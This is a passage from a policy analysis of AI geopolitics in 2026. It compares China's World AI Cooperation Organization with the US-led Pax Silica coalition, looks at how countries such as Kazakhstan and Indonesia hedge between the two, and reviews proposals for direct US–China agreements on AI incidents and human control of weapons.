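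A supporter of Amodei's coalition could answer that a government with a seat at the UN does not necessarily represent its people. Where each state has one vote, an unelected ruler counts for as much as an elected parliament. This is a fair criticism of the UN, but it is a weaker defence of Pax Silica, which includes Qatar, which is not a democracy, and leaves out Brazil and South Africa, which are.

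Xiong's argument about development is more original. Most countries do not build frontier models, Xiong writes, so their first question is how to acquire the means to build, deploy and govern any AI system at all. A health ministry that buys a diagnostic system needs people who can test it on local patients and who know enough to reject it if it fails. Without them, the ministry cannot enforce even good rules. On this view, training and infrastructure are part of governance and should not have to wait for governments to agree on rules.

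Shen Yi, a Fudan scholar whom Xiong quotes at length, wants AI to be "accessible, usable, affordable, maintainable, and auditable" for the societies that depend on it. He warns against closed platforms, which tie a country to one supplier, and against treating sovereignty as a reason to rebuild everything from scratch, which wastes money and leaves a country behind. Helberg makes almost the same complaint about digital sovereignty. Both men think a small country should build on foreign technology, but they disagree about whose. Shen would add that the country must be able to inspect and maintain what it uses.

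Putting development first has a drawback, because frontier models can harm countries that did not build them. A criminal can use a model to attack a Zambian bank whether or not Zambia has an AI industry. The case for a UN role therefore also needs an argument about safety. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, provides one. An OECD monitor recorded about 400 AI incidents in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024, though it relies on news coverage, so part of the rise may reflect greater press interest. The contributors argue that governments need a common framework centred on the UN, because AI risks cross borders, national rules cannot contain them and no country can escape them. They add that export controls have failed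 to stop AI from spreading and have made countries less willing and able to cooperate on safety.

That is a good argument for including both China and the United States, but a weaker one for working through the UN. Companies in those two countries build nearly all frontier models, so an agreement among a few governments could cover most of the danger at its source. A UN process adds the consent of other countries, which matters more for rules about using AI than for rules about building the most powerful models.

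Beijing also has its own reason to prefer the UN, because China has no vote in the OECD or the G7, while developing countries form a majority in the General Assembly. In 2024 the Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Chinese resolution on building AI capacity.

### What WAICO's members signed

The founding agreement, which Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental body. Press accounts of the membership differ. Developing Telecoms counted 30 founders. Vietnam was not among the first signatories, and its chargé d'affaires in Beijing signed on 31 July, according to EIN Presswire's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*. The list annexed to SESEC's account separates the founders from the later signatories.

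| Region | Founders, 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (with Russia) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
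| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

SESEC reports that a Chinese government-linked centre estimates these 37 countries have nearly half of the world's territory and population. Their populations add up to closer to 40 per cent of the world total, and China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of that.

WAICO's Council takes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out. The Council can admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers, and set up subsidiary bodies and working groups. If the Council cannot reach consensus, it decides by a two-thirds majority. If each of the 37 members has one vote and all of them take part, 25 votes would pass a decision and 13 would block it. China would then have no veto and could be outvoted, at least on paper.

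WAICO's staff and funding may matter more than its members' votes. Neither SESEC nor China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) mentions a budget or a scale of contributions. Most members are poor, so China will probably pay a large share of the costs, and a Secretariat that depends on one government for its salaries has reason to listen to that government. SESEC reported after the signing that WAICO was still settling its leadership.

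In November 2026 the standing committee of China's legislature ratified the agreement. According to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was taking the lead in doing so. Guo counted 38 founding members, one more than SESEC's list, and promised to work on getting the organisation physically running. Ratification normally binds a government to a treaty it has signed, and his remarks suggest that most members had not yet ratified four months after the ceremony. WAICO therefore has little record to judge it by.

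WAICO's relation to the UN is friendly but informal. Its members accept the purposes of the UN Charter, and one of its three work priorities is to help the UN play a better role, in particular by carrying out the Global Digital Compact. The other two are building AI capacity and matching countries that need AI projects with those that can supply them. But Caixin Global (2026) points out that WAICO sits outside the UN system, and neither the ministry nor SESEC describes any duty to report to the General Assembly. SESEC sees the organisation as the product of years of Chinese effort to build an alternative governance system instead of accepting existing rules. Supporters could reasonably reply that a separate body can run projects while the UN debates principles. But WAICO also gives China an organisation in which the United States has no vote, while Chinese officials continue to describe the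 UN as the main channel.

The benefits on offer come mostly from China. In his speech Xi promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. He also promised to set up centres for applying AI with regional groups including the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the African Union, the Arab League and BRICS, and said China would deploy its "Mazu" weather-warning system in 30 countries, according to Caixin Global. If the more than 130 countries of the G77, the UN's main grouping of developing states, shared the training places equally, each would get about seven a year, which could help a small ministry but would not give a country an AI industry.

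Countries can apparently get much of this without joining WAICO, since the centres serve regional groups that include many non-members. The list also includes no promise of chips. Hun Manet, the prime minister of Cambodia, a founding member, asked in his speech for broader access to advanced models and computing power.

### Safety powers

WAICO's members share the aim of safe and trustworthy AI, and SESEC lists mitigating risks among WAICO's purposes, but safety is not one of its three work priorities. Neither SESEC nor the ministry describes WAICO as having the power to test models, require developers to submit them, issue binding standards, or collect and share incident reports.

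RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards and ensuring interoperability among WAICO's main functions. A body can harmonise existing standards, or bring them into line with one another, by recommendation. WAICO's recommendations could still carry weight, because a ministry with few engineers may adopt whatever technical specification comes with the equipment and training it receives.

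*World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a Chinese analysis, by the Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute, that credits WAICO with coordinating rules on the risk classes of large models, running a fund for training and computing infrastructure, and responding jointly to AI attacks across borders. The official account of the agreement mentions none of these, so they are better read as hopes for the organisation than as functions it has.

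The closest thing to a safety programme came from the conference, not the treaty. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that the organisers' Chair's Statement called for technical monitoring, early warning of risks, emergency response and "necessary international crisis-management mechanisms". The statement is not binding, but it shows that Chinese officials have these mechanisms in mind. The Council could create a working group on incidents or testing without amending the agreement, because it already has the power to set up subsidiary bodies.

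WAICO's respect for national sovereignty makes it unlikely to gain stronger powers, such as inspecting models. Inspections would have to begin with Chinese companies, since China is the only member whose firms build frontier models. Beijing would have to let a Council of developing countries, including Russia, examine its most valuable technology. Washington also rejects international control of AI on grounds of sovereignty, so the two governments agree on this more than their speeches suggest.

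### How open is WAICO?

Critics describe WAICO as a Chinese-led bloc. China proposed the organization, which is based in Shanghai, and will host its staff. No major US ally was among the founders. Developing Telecoms expects WAICO to strengthen China's standing in the Global South and give Xi a forum for influencing standards, and warns that the split could produce separate systems of standards, infrastructure and law. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that an Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries" that the AI race leaves behind.

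Supporters note that participation does not depend on a country's values or system of government and that members may also join Pax Silica. WAICO is therefore not a bloc in the strict sense, but critics can still be right about its effect, because a group with open terms may serve one member's interests.

Membership is open only to states, and the Council must approve every applicant. China does not regard Taiwan as a state, so Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, has no realistic way to join, although the US-led side counts it as a participant. No applicant has publicly tested how the Council will use its discretion.

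The make-up of the founding group is weak evidence of exclusion. The United States sent its warnings to partners after the July signing, so they cannot explain why rich democracies did not sign. Those governments probably saw little to gain from WAICO, which offers training and projects they do not need and whose host they distrust. The division is also less clear than either side implies. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both WAICO and the Global Partnership on AI, an OECD-hosted initiative whose members commit themselves to human rights and shared democratic values, although Xiong treats the first as a club for poor countries and the second as a club for rich ones. Xiong also places every WAICO founder in the Global South, which is a poor description of Russia and Belarus.

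Guterres's presence at the signing gives China's case limited support. He called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative, which is warmer than protocol required. But his attendance did not make the UN a member, just as the Thai prime minister's speech at the opening ceremony did not make Thailand one. According to Caixin Global, Guterres also asked for mutually recognised standards for testing models, identifying risks and assigning liability, work that is not among WAICO's three priorities.

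Unconditional membership also removes a source of pressure on governments. A government that uses AI to track dissidents can join on the same terms as one that does not, and can send its officials on the same courses. Chinese officials regard this as respect for sovereignty. Anyone who accepts Amodei's fear of automated repression would consider it the most serious defect in the design, and any universal organisation would have the same defect.

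### Open models and scarce chips

China also has a material interest in openness. When a company sells access to a closed model, every answer uses the company's own chips, so a shortage of chips limits how many customers it can serve. If it releases an open-weight model, the hospital or cloud company that runs the model supplies the computing power. A Chinese firm can therefore win users in Indonesia or Kenya without giving up chips it needs for training and domestic customers. Engineers there learn its tools and build on its models, and some may later pay for its cloud services. Export controls give Chinese developers one more reason to publish their models.

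Chinese diplomats defend this commercial strategy on grounds of fairness. At the UN's dialogue in July 2026, Washington warned that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while Beijing presented its low-cost open-source models as a public good that could reduce global inequality, TNW reports. Guterres praised China's open-source work in Shanghai the following week. Such models do benefit users. A university, for example, can adapt an open-weight model to a local language, run it on its own machines without sending data abroad, and keep it if relations with Beijing worsen. But the university still needs chips, electricity and skilled staff, and it depends on the developer for improved versions.

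The Zhongjiao institute describes Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek as available without geopolitical conditions, and American releases as tools for locking customers in. It has a point about Meta's Llama, whose licence required very large companies to ask for permission. But OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025 under a standard permissive licence, and Alibaba has kept some of its largest Qwen models closed. Companies in both countries release open models when it suits them, and WAICO's stated priorities do not oblige Chinese developers to keep doing so.

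A general rule against exclusion would also help China more than most countries, because it is the main target of controls on advanced chips. Shen's proposal to judge AI progress by public benefit rather than model size or investment suits China, which trails the United States in computing power, although it may be the right measure for Zambia too. Beijing opposes unilateral measures that disrupt the AI supply chain, yet it restricts exports of rare earths on which other countries' manufacturers depend. A rule that covered minerals as well as chips would take away one of China's strongest means of pressure, so Chinese support for it would be much better evidence that Beijing is acting on principle than the release of another model.

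## Why many countries refuse to choose a side

Washington and Beijing each warn other governments against depending on the rival power. Many governments believe both warnings, so they hedge by keeping ties with both powers to avoid depending on either. Only one government is known to have joined both groups. More often, a government signs with one power while still talking to the other and buying from it.

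### What a second supplier is worth

American companies sell the best chips and the most capable models. Chinese companies offer open-weight models that are cheaper and good enough for many uses, and the Chinese state offers finance. The AidData research lab has found official Chinese grants and loans for projects that use or support AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to an Associated Press report in Business Standard. Nigeria, Zambia and Ghana are among the largest recipients.

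Buyers already combine American and Chinese technology. In September 2026 the Saudi company Humain launched a platform built on a Chinese open model, and Saudi Arabia also has a deal with Nvidia to expand its computing power. Takahiro Tsuchiya of Kyoto University of Foreign Studies expects that even Japan, one of America's closest allies, will not reject cheaper Chinese models for "lower-risk applications".

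A second supplier also improves the terms a country can get from the first, even if the country never buys from the second. Suppose American AI is worth 10 units of national benefit to a country and Chinese AI is worth 7. If the country can buy only from America, Washington can demand concessions worth almost 10, such as mineral rights or support in a trade dispute, and the country still gains by accepting. If China then offers its AI in return for concessions worth 2, the country can get a net benefit of 5 from China, so Washington can demand concessions worth no more than 5.

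Refusing to choose a side gives a country bargaining power only if it can really switch suppliers. A health ministry that has built its software around one company's cloud service, and trained its staff on it, would pay heavily to leave, and the supplier knows it. Bargaining power also depends on how much the US and China want the country on their side. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues that Beijing has to court other governments to build a coalition, whereas Washington already has a network of allies. He thinks this gives power to "swing countries", as he calls them.

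Uncertainty about whether policies will last is another reason to wait. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer calls Pax Silica "good" and "overdue", but asks why a government would bet on Trump's policies when they "might not have staying power". The worry is reasonable, since Washington dropped its three-tier system for chip exports within four months of publishing it. A government that ties its data centres to one power's rules cannot easily undo the choice if the rules change.

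Hedging also has drawbacks. A country that uses both suppliers has to pay for two sets of skills and security checks, and may get worse access to each supplier. Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment think that countries such as Britain and Germany, which have large economies but no powerful frontier models of their own, may need to align with the United States to get data centres and chips. Chinese models could also become harder to get, as Beijing is weighing restrictions on overseas access to some of its leading models, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post.

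Governments have combined the two sides' texts in quite different ways:

| | Pax Silica Declaration | San Francisco Declaration, 15 November 2026 | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | June 2026 | Did not sign | Founder, July 2026 |
| Singapore | December 2025 | Signed | Considering membership |
| Australia | December 2025 | Signed | Not a member |
| India | February 2026 | Signed | Not a member |
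| European Union | June 2026 | Did not sign | Not a member |
| Indonesia | Did not sign | Did not sign | Founder, July 2026 |
| Brazil | Did not sign | Did not sign | Founder, July 2026 |

### Kazakhstan in both groups

On 25 June 2026 Zhaslan Madiyev, Kazakhstan's AI minister, signed the Pax Silica Declaration and the AI Opportunity Statement in Washington, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026). Three weeks later he attended the signing in Shanghai that made Kazakhstan a founder of WAICO. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told the conference there that no country should remain "only a consumer of artificial intelligence". The Chinese hosts sat him beside Xi and had him speak before the UN Secretary-General, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* by RUSI, a British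 defence think tank. RUSI says Kazakhstan joined both initiatives because it needs technology from both powers and a say in the rules.

Kazakhstan has yet to receive most of what it hopes to gain from Pax Silica. Qazinform's *Kazakhstan joins U.S.-led Pax Silica initiative* lists investment, technology transfer, and help with semiconductors, batteries and mineral processing. One definite offer is the Foundry School, a training programme for engineers and entrepreneurs in Pax Silica countries, developed with Stanford University.

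The larger sums come from deals outside both groups. In 2026 Kazakhstan agreed on a "data centre valley" project that involves Nvidia and could bring in as much as $10 billion. Chinese direct investment in Kazakhstan had already reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025, before WAICO existed. These figures suggest that Kazakhstan was already attractive to both powers, which is probably why it was able to join both groups. They do not show that it benefited financially from joining both.

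Kazakhstan's main attraction is its minerals. It mined about 40 per cent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 per cent of what American civilian reactors bought that year, second only to Canada, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). Nuclear fuel matters to the AI supply chain because data centres need a great deal of electricity. The mining company Eurasian Resources Group also plans to produce 15 tonnes of gallium a year in Kazakhstan. Gallium is used to make chips, and other countries rely on Chinese refineries for it.

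Kazakhstan has given up very little so far, because neither text imposes much on members, but it has risked American goodwill. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat now at Harvard, told the Associated Press that the country benefits from both powers but is in a "very precarious spot".

### Signing with Washington while dealing with Beijing

Singapore and Australia have aligned themselves more closely with the United States than Kazakhstan has. Both signed the founding declaration of Pax Silica and then the San Francisco Declaration. The Standard reports that within days both were also dealing with Beijing, Australia through its new dialogue on AI safety and Singapore on uses of AI in healthcare and manufacturing.

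Neither country had to give up its dealings with China to sign. Singapore benefits from American companies, including Anthropic, which is setting up an office there, although companies can do this without a declaration between governments. The November US rule on remote access to chips still covers Singapore. In October Singapore said it was considering joining WAICO. Its membership would be a much harder case for Washington than Kazakhstan, because Singapore is a founding partner and a centre of computing for Southeast Asia.

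Australia's dialogue with China is easier to defend because it is a conversation between two governments, not membership of a rival organisation. The United States is itself discussing AI safety warnings with China, so a rule forbidding Australia to do the same would be hard to justify.

India hedges mainly against the United States, which placed it in the middle tier for chips in January 2025 and left it out of the Pax Silica launch that December. Washington invited India the following month, and India signed in February 2026. *India Signs the Pax Silica* (Bhandari, 2026) describes this as a reversal in India's favour. Washington had not yet attached any licence requirement to the declaration's promise of access to AI technology. India badly needs that access because much of its AI computing runs on Nvidia and Google chips.

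In return, India accepted closer scrutiny of its trade with China, though in a separate agreement. Its interim trade deal with the United States commits both sides to set rules of origin, which determine where a product was made and so make it harder to pass off Chinese goods as Indian. Bhandari notes that other countries' deals only reserve the right to set such rules. He still expects India to guard against a crippling dependence on American technology. If it shuts Chinese companies out of its AI supply chains, he expects it to decide independently of Washington, as it did with Huawei in telecommunications.

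The European Union signed in June 2026 while keeping its binding AI law, the AI Act. An EU spokesman told Axios that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation" (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026). The EU received a place in the group and the prospect of regular talks with Washington on frontier models, chip supply and cybersecurity. The European Commission, which had recently adopted a package of measures that included a second Chips Act, presented its signature as a contribution to Europe's own "tech sovereignty".

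The EU therefore hedges mainly by building its own technology, which is slower and more expensive than buying from China but does not provoke Washington. Europe has some basis for trying, since the French company Mistral released a model in October that outperforms some advanced Chinese ones. But Europe would still need foreign chips for a long time, and its position would be tested most if the US demanded a weaker AI Act in exchange for them.

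Some partners would accept controls if they helped write them. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should take part in the process, so that everyone applies similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed". He describes his country's goal as "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners" in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). Bhandari observes that the Emirates have also been working more with China on AI.

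### Indonesia and Brazil

Indonesia joined WAICO but wants access to both sides. Mari Pangestu, vice chair of its National Economic Council, said in October, "We should be able to be part of both," and that Indonesia should "choose the best system". Like Kazakhstan, it has minerals to offer, mainly nickel and copper. Joining WAICO gave it a seat on the Council and a possible claim on Chinese projects, but the organisation had barely begun work by November, so there are few benefits to measure yet. Indonesia may have given up a place in Pax Silica if Washington holds to its position on dual membership, though it was not a member at the time and it is unclear whether it would have been invited.

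Brazil is also a founder of WAICO and outside Pax Silica, but it has accepted texts from both the Chinese and US sides. It belongs to the OECD-hosted Global Partnership on AI, and as a G20 member it backed the US-promoted Carolina Principles. None of these commitments required it to leave another group. Joining WAICO may not settle Brazil's policy for long. Before the presidential run-off in October 2026, RUSI expected pressure from China, the United States and Europe to constrain Brazil's foreign policy whichever candidate won.

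Both countries gain less than Kazakhstan does, at least on the public record. WAICO gives them a vote and perhaps some training. Non-members can get much of the same help from China, so the founders may have joined as much to influence the organisation as to get help from it.

### The cost of hosting a coalition

Joining a coalition can provoke opposition at home, as it has in the Philippines. The Philippine government agreed to develop a large industrial and data centre hub at New Clark City as part of Pax Silica. More than 70 organisations have since formed the Network Opposed to Pax Silica, and tens of thousands of people have joined protests, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026). Farmers, students and activists say the project would strain scarce water and electricity and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people.

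According to government estimates, the hub could use up to 90 million litres of water a day, enough to supply about 600,000 people at 150 litres each. This is an upper estimate for the finished site, but that will do little to reassure people in districts where tap water is unreliable.

Any project of that size would meet much of this opposition. A Chinese data centre would also need water and land, and cities in California have paused new data centres with no foreign government involved. But the project in the Philippines carries the coalition's name, and in August protesters gathered outside the US embassy. The government therefore has to defend its alignment with the US as well as the project itself. Governments that have signed only a declaration have avoided this, which is one reason a signature is a poor measure of how far a country has taken sides.

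### Swing states as brokers

Hedging is usually described as self-protection, but a more ambitious theory is that countries between the two powers can shape the rules for everyone. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, calls these countries "technological swing states", meaning they have real technical capacity and no exclusive allegiance, but cannot impose rules on others.

One argument for not choosing a side is that a capable country with links to both the United States and China can gain influence by running procedures that both find believable, or by translating one side's rules into terms the other can accept. The two powers cannot credibly check each other's AI capabilities or promises. Inspecting a model cannot settle whether it is trustworthy, because nobody can fully explain why a large model gives a particular answer, even with access to all its parameters, and companies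 and governments have reasons to keep what they know secret. Regulators therefore rely on procedures such as certification, outside audits and required disclosures.

Tran identifies three strategies, illustrated by South Korea, Singapore and India. South Korea delays and hedges. It depends on the United States for its security, but more than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024. When Washington restricted chipmaking equipment in 2022 and 2023, Seoul won waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories. Singapore aligns selectively, working with each power on particular tasks. Its AI governance framework, first issued in 2019, draws on international practice, and industry groups have adopted it as a template. India reframes the debate, and as host of the G20 in 2023 it moved discussion towards development and inclusion. Tran finds similar language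 in later negotiations.

These cases support a weaker claim than the theory makes. South Korea gained time, but in mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might revoke the waivers, so the arrangement depended on American goodwill. Singapore influenced companies and its neighbours. India changed the words governments use. WAICO now promotes itself under "AI for All", a slogan India used first, although such a general phrase could easily have more than one origin. No swing state in these cases certified a model or verified a promise on behalf of both Washington and Beijing, which would be the clearest evidence of brokerage.

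All three countries also signed the San Francisco Declaration later in 2026, and none belongs to WAICO. They may still mediate, but they would now do so as members of the American group, which gives Beijing less reason to trust them. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups, but its influence comes from uranium and minerals, and it lacks the technical institutions that Tran's mechanism needs.

Tran presents the paper's network theory as a way of thinking rather than a tested model, describes the three cases as selective, and leaves out Indonesia, Brazil and the Emirates.

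### "You can't have it both ways"

The strongest objection to hedging comes from the US State Department, whose draft letter of August 2026 warned partners against also joining WAICO, saying, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." According to The Jerusalem Post, the letter described signing the Pax Silica Declaration as a commitment that a government cannot hold alongside "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". A US official explained the letter's purpose by saying "you can't have it both ways". The department's public warning in October was vaguer, cautioning partners against "substantively engaging" with rival initiatives.

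There is a serious argument for asking coalition members to choose a side. Partners in a supply-chain coalition may share what they know about smuggling routes, weak points in ports and companies they distrust. They may also host chips that China cannot legally buy. If one member lets Chinese companies rent those chips or run its networks, the others' restraint achieves little. On this view, it is also unfair for a government to accept the coalition's investment while publicly supporting its competitor.

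WAICO membership is a bad test for this danger because WAICO does not require members to share technology or forbid them to protect it. The State Department's test would also miss Saudi Arabia, which is not a member but already combines a Chinese model with a deal for advanced American chips. Conditions on particular projects would deal with the risk more directly, for example by specifying who may rent computing power in a data centre and who maintains its network. The Times of Central Asia similarly argues that what matters in Kazakhstan's case is what the country agrees to do through WAICO and whether that affects specific Pax Silica projects.

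A membership test makes more sense if the aim is to deny China support. Reuters reported that the United States hopes to deprive China of resources in the AI race by making countries choose. But that aim requires more of partners than keeping technology safe does, and the Pax Silica texts do not mention it. Kazakhstan pushed back within two weeks of the Reuters story, as did Uzbekistan, which has signed up only to WAICO but wants closer cooperation with Washington, according to IntelliNews' *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026).

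Washington does not appear to have enforced the rule. The Standard still counted Kazakhstan in both groups after the Shenzhen summit in late November. Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration, but neither did any other government that joined Pax Silica in June, so its absence proves nothing yet. The evidence of enforcement would be clearer if most of those governments signed later and Kazakhstan did not. Maxwell reports that Bloomberg expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign soon after the first ten.

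Washington could start enforcement quietly by leaving a country off the new working groups or giving its projects no money. It could also delay export licences for advanced chips, which would hurt far more because a "data centre valley" is of little use without them. Removing the country from the group would be the most public step and perhaps the least useful, since the United States would lose influence over a supplier of uranium while China lost nothing. The phrase "substantively engaging" would let officials avoid this by tolerating nominal membership and objecting only if a country took an active role, such as hosting WAICO's meetings, which Tokayev has offered to do in Astana.

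Going by published counts such as ITIF's, neither group appears to have gained more than about one member since August. A threat can influence governments without being carried out, and some may be waiting to see what happens to Kazakhstan. It is also possible that most of the governments that wanted to join either group had already done so.

### Carrying tests between the groups

Hedging countries have officials in contact with both sides, so they could help spread common rules. Australia, for example, could use the same test to measure how much an American model and a Chinese one help with cyberattacks, publish the method, and discuss the results in Washington and Beijing. It could test an open-weight Chinese model without the developer's permission, but testing a closed American model properly would require the company's cooperation. Kazakhstan could propose the same definition of an AI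 incident in WAICO and in Pax Silica, but it would probably need outside experts to write it.

Countries that avoid choosing a side have mixed interests in common rules, because the rivalry gives them bargaining power. Compatible tests would help them. A hospital system that accepts the same test results from American and Chinese suppliers can switch between them more cheaply, which strengthens its bargaining position. These countries would be less happy with a joint US–China agreement to limit the most capable models if it led both powers to offer less, or let the two settle terms without other countries. They are therefore more likely to promote shared ways of measuring AI than shared limits on it.

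Most of these countries have benefited so far. Singapore's cooperation with Beijing covers healthcare and manufacturing, and Kazakhstan's announcements cover investment, training and minerals. Australia's dialogue is the exception, because its stated subject is safety. The two governments agreed to it only in November 2026. Whether it leads to shared tests will depend partly on whether Canberra sends people who know how to run them.

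## The case for direct US–China agreement on a few dangers

Australia or Singapore can pass an AI testing method between Washington and Beijing, but neither can warn China that an American company has lost control of an AI system, or stop the American or Chinese military from letting a machine make a launch decision. Some officials and researchers in both countries therefore argue that the two powers should agree directly on a short list of dangers, while continuing to compete and leaving most of their AI policies unchanged.

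Proposals usually call for the two governments to warn each other about serious AI incidents, keep humans in control of weapons (above all nuclear ones), test advanced models before release, and keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and criminals. Each side has its own reasons to want all four, since a model that helps someone make a pathogen threatens China as much as the United States.

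### Who wants a bilateral minimum

The main advocate in Washington is Treasury Secretary Bessent, a hawk on most other questions about Chinese AI. He has warned that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the race, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade*. In May 2026 he said he doubted there would be any talks if China were ahead, as The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reported. Kratsios, who rejects centralised global control of AI, told Fox News in September that talks with China on avoiding shared risks could be fruitful.

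Trump has been less steady. On the morning of the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "our guardrail is the DOJ", the Justice Department (Los Angeles Times, *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI*, 2026). By November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not put America in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no such restrictions (The Indian Express, *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*). He is wrong about China, whose internet regulator assesses the security of models before their release.

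Xi told Trump at the White House that both countries had "the capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control. His government's 2025 emergency response plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank.

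Scientists were discussing such a list before the two governments held any official talks on AI. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading Chinese and Western researchers, began in 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants, among them the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, signed a statement of "red lines" for AI. One is that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, and another is that none should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. According to IAPS's *International AI safety dialogues*, a public statement like this can establish that experts in both countries are worried and that each side knows the other is. The scientists wanted more than a bilateral deal, and in Venice that September they called for an international body to bring national safety authorities together.

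Think-tank researchers mostly agree on the topics but disagree about how much to ask for. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) makes the most modest proposal, that technical officials meet regularly to exchange methods for testing models and reducing their risks, without bargaining. The industry analyst Paul Triolo wants the two governments to define red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and model theft. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who wants tighter export controls, also wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's. MacCarthy and Schonander think both ideas ask too much, because red lines need a minimum of trust that routine exchanges would first have to restore.

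All of them would start with the two countries whose companies build nearly all frontier models. Karson and Koh add that a small number of parties makes coordination easier and brings fewer competing political agendas. Secrecy is a further reason, because a useful warning may describe a software weakness that nobody has yet repaired, and a government would be foolish to send that to 193 countries.

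### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first official talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander blame this mismatch for the discussion drifting into trade and politics. In their separate published accounts afterwards, the United States raised China's misuse of AI and China objected to American technology restrictions.

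Six months later Joe Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Neither leader made his country's restraint depend on the other's. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Their statement is still the most specific limit on AI use that both governments have publicly confirmed.

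Official talks then lapsed for more than two years, which Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds remarkable given the growing number of incidents involving frontier systems. MacCarthy and Schonander date the turning point to April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. The two governments' accounts of four meetings since then overlap only in part:

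| Meeting in 2026 | Both governments report | Only Washington reports | Only Beijing reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Agreement to hold government talks on AI | A planned "protocol" to keep powerful models from non-state actors | Nothing further |
| New York, 20 September | Talks that touched on AI | An American proposal for a system to notify each other of incidents | That the AI talks formed part of the trade consultations |
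| Washington, 24 September | A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November, and a channel for AI incidents | Agreement to use the term "super intelligence" | Nothing further |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | That the leaders discussed AI | "Joint guardrails", and human involvement in military decisions | Xi's call to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control |

The status of the May agreement is slightly unclear. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the leaders discussed an official dialogue without formalising it. But China's foreign ministry said on 19 May that the two heads of state had agreed to hold one, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They probably agreed to talk without settling who would meet or when. Bessent expected discussions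 on the protocol to start within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to start.

The two governments described the New York meeting differently. Bessent announced a new body, the "US-China AI dialogue", and the proposed notification system. Sedensky (2026) noted in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* that Chinese state media mentioned issues "relating to AI" but gave no specifics. Four days later, China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

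The US and Chinese accounts converged at the Washington summit. The White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and the Chinese announcement in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) both include the dialogue, the November round and the incident channel. The channel is therefore the year's firmest result, although it was not yet operating in mid-November.

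Everything announced since then rests mainly on American statements. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Chinese accounts of the September and November summits do not mention testing.

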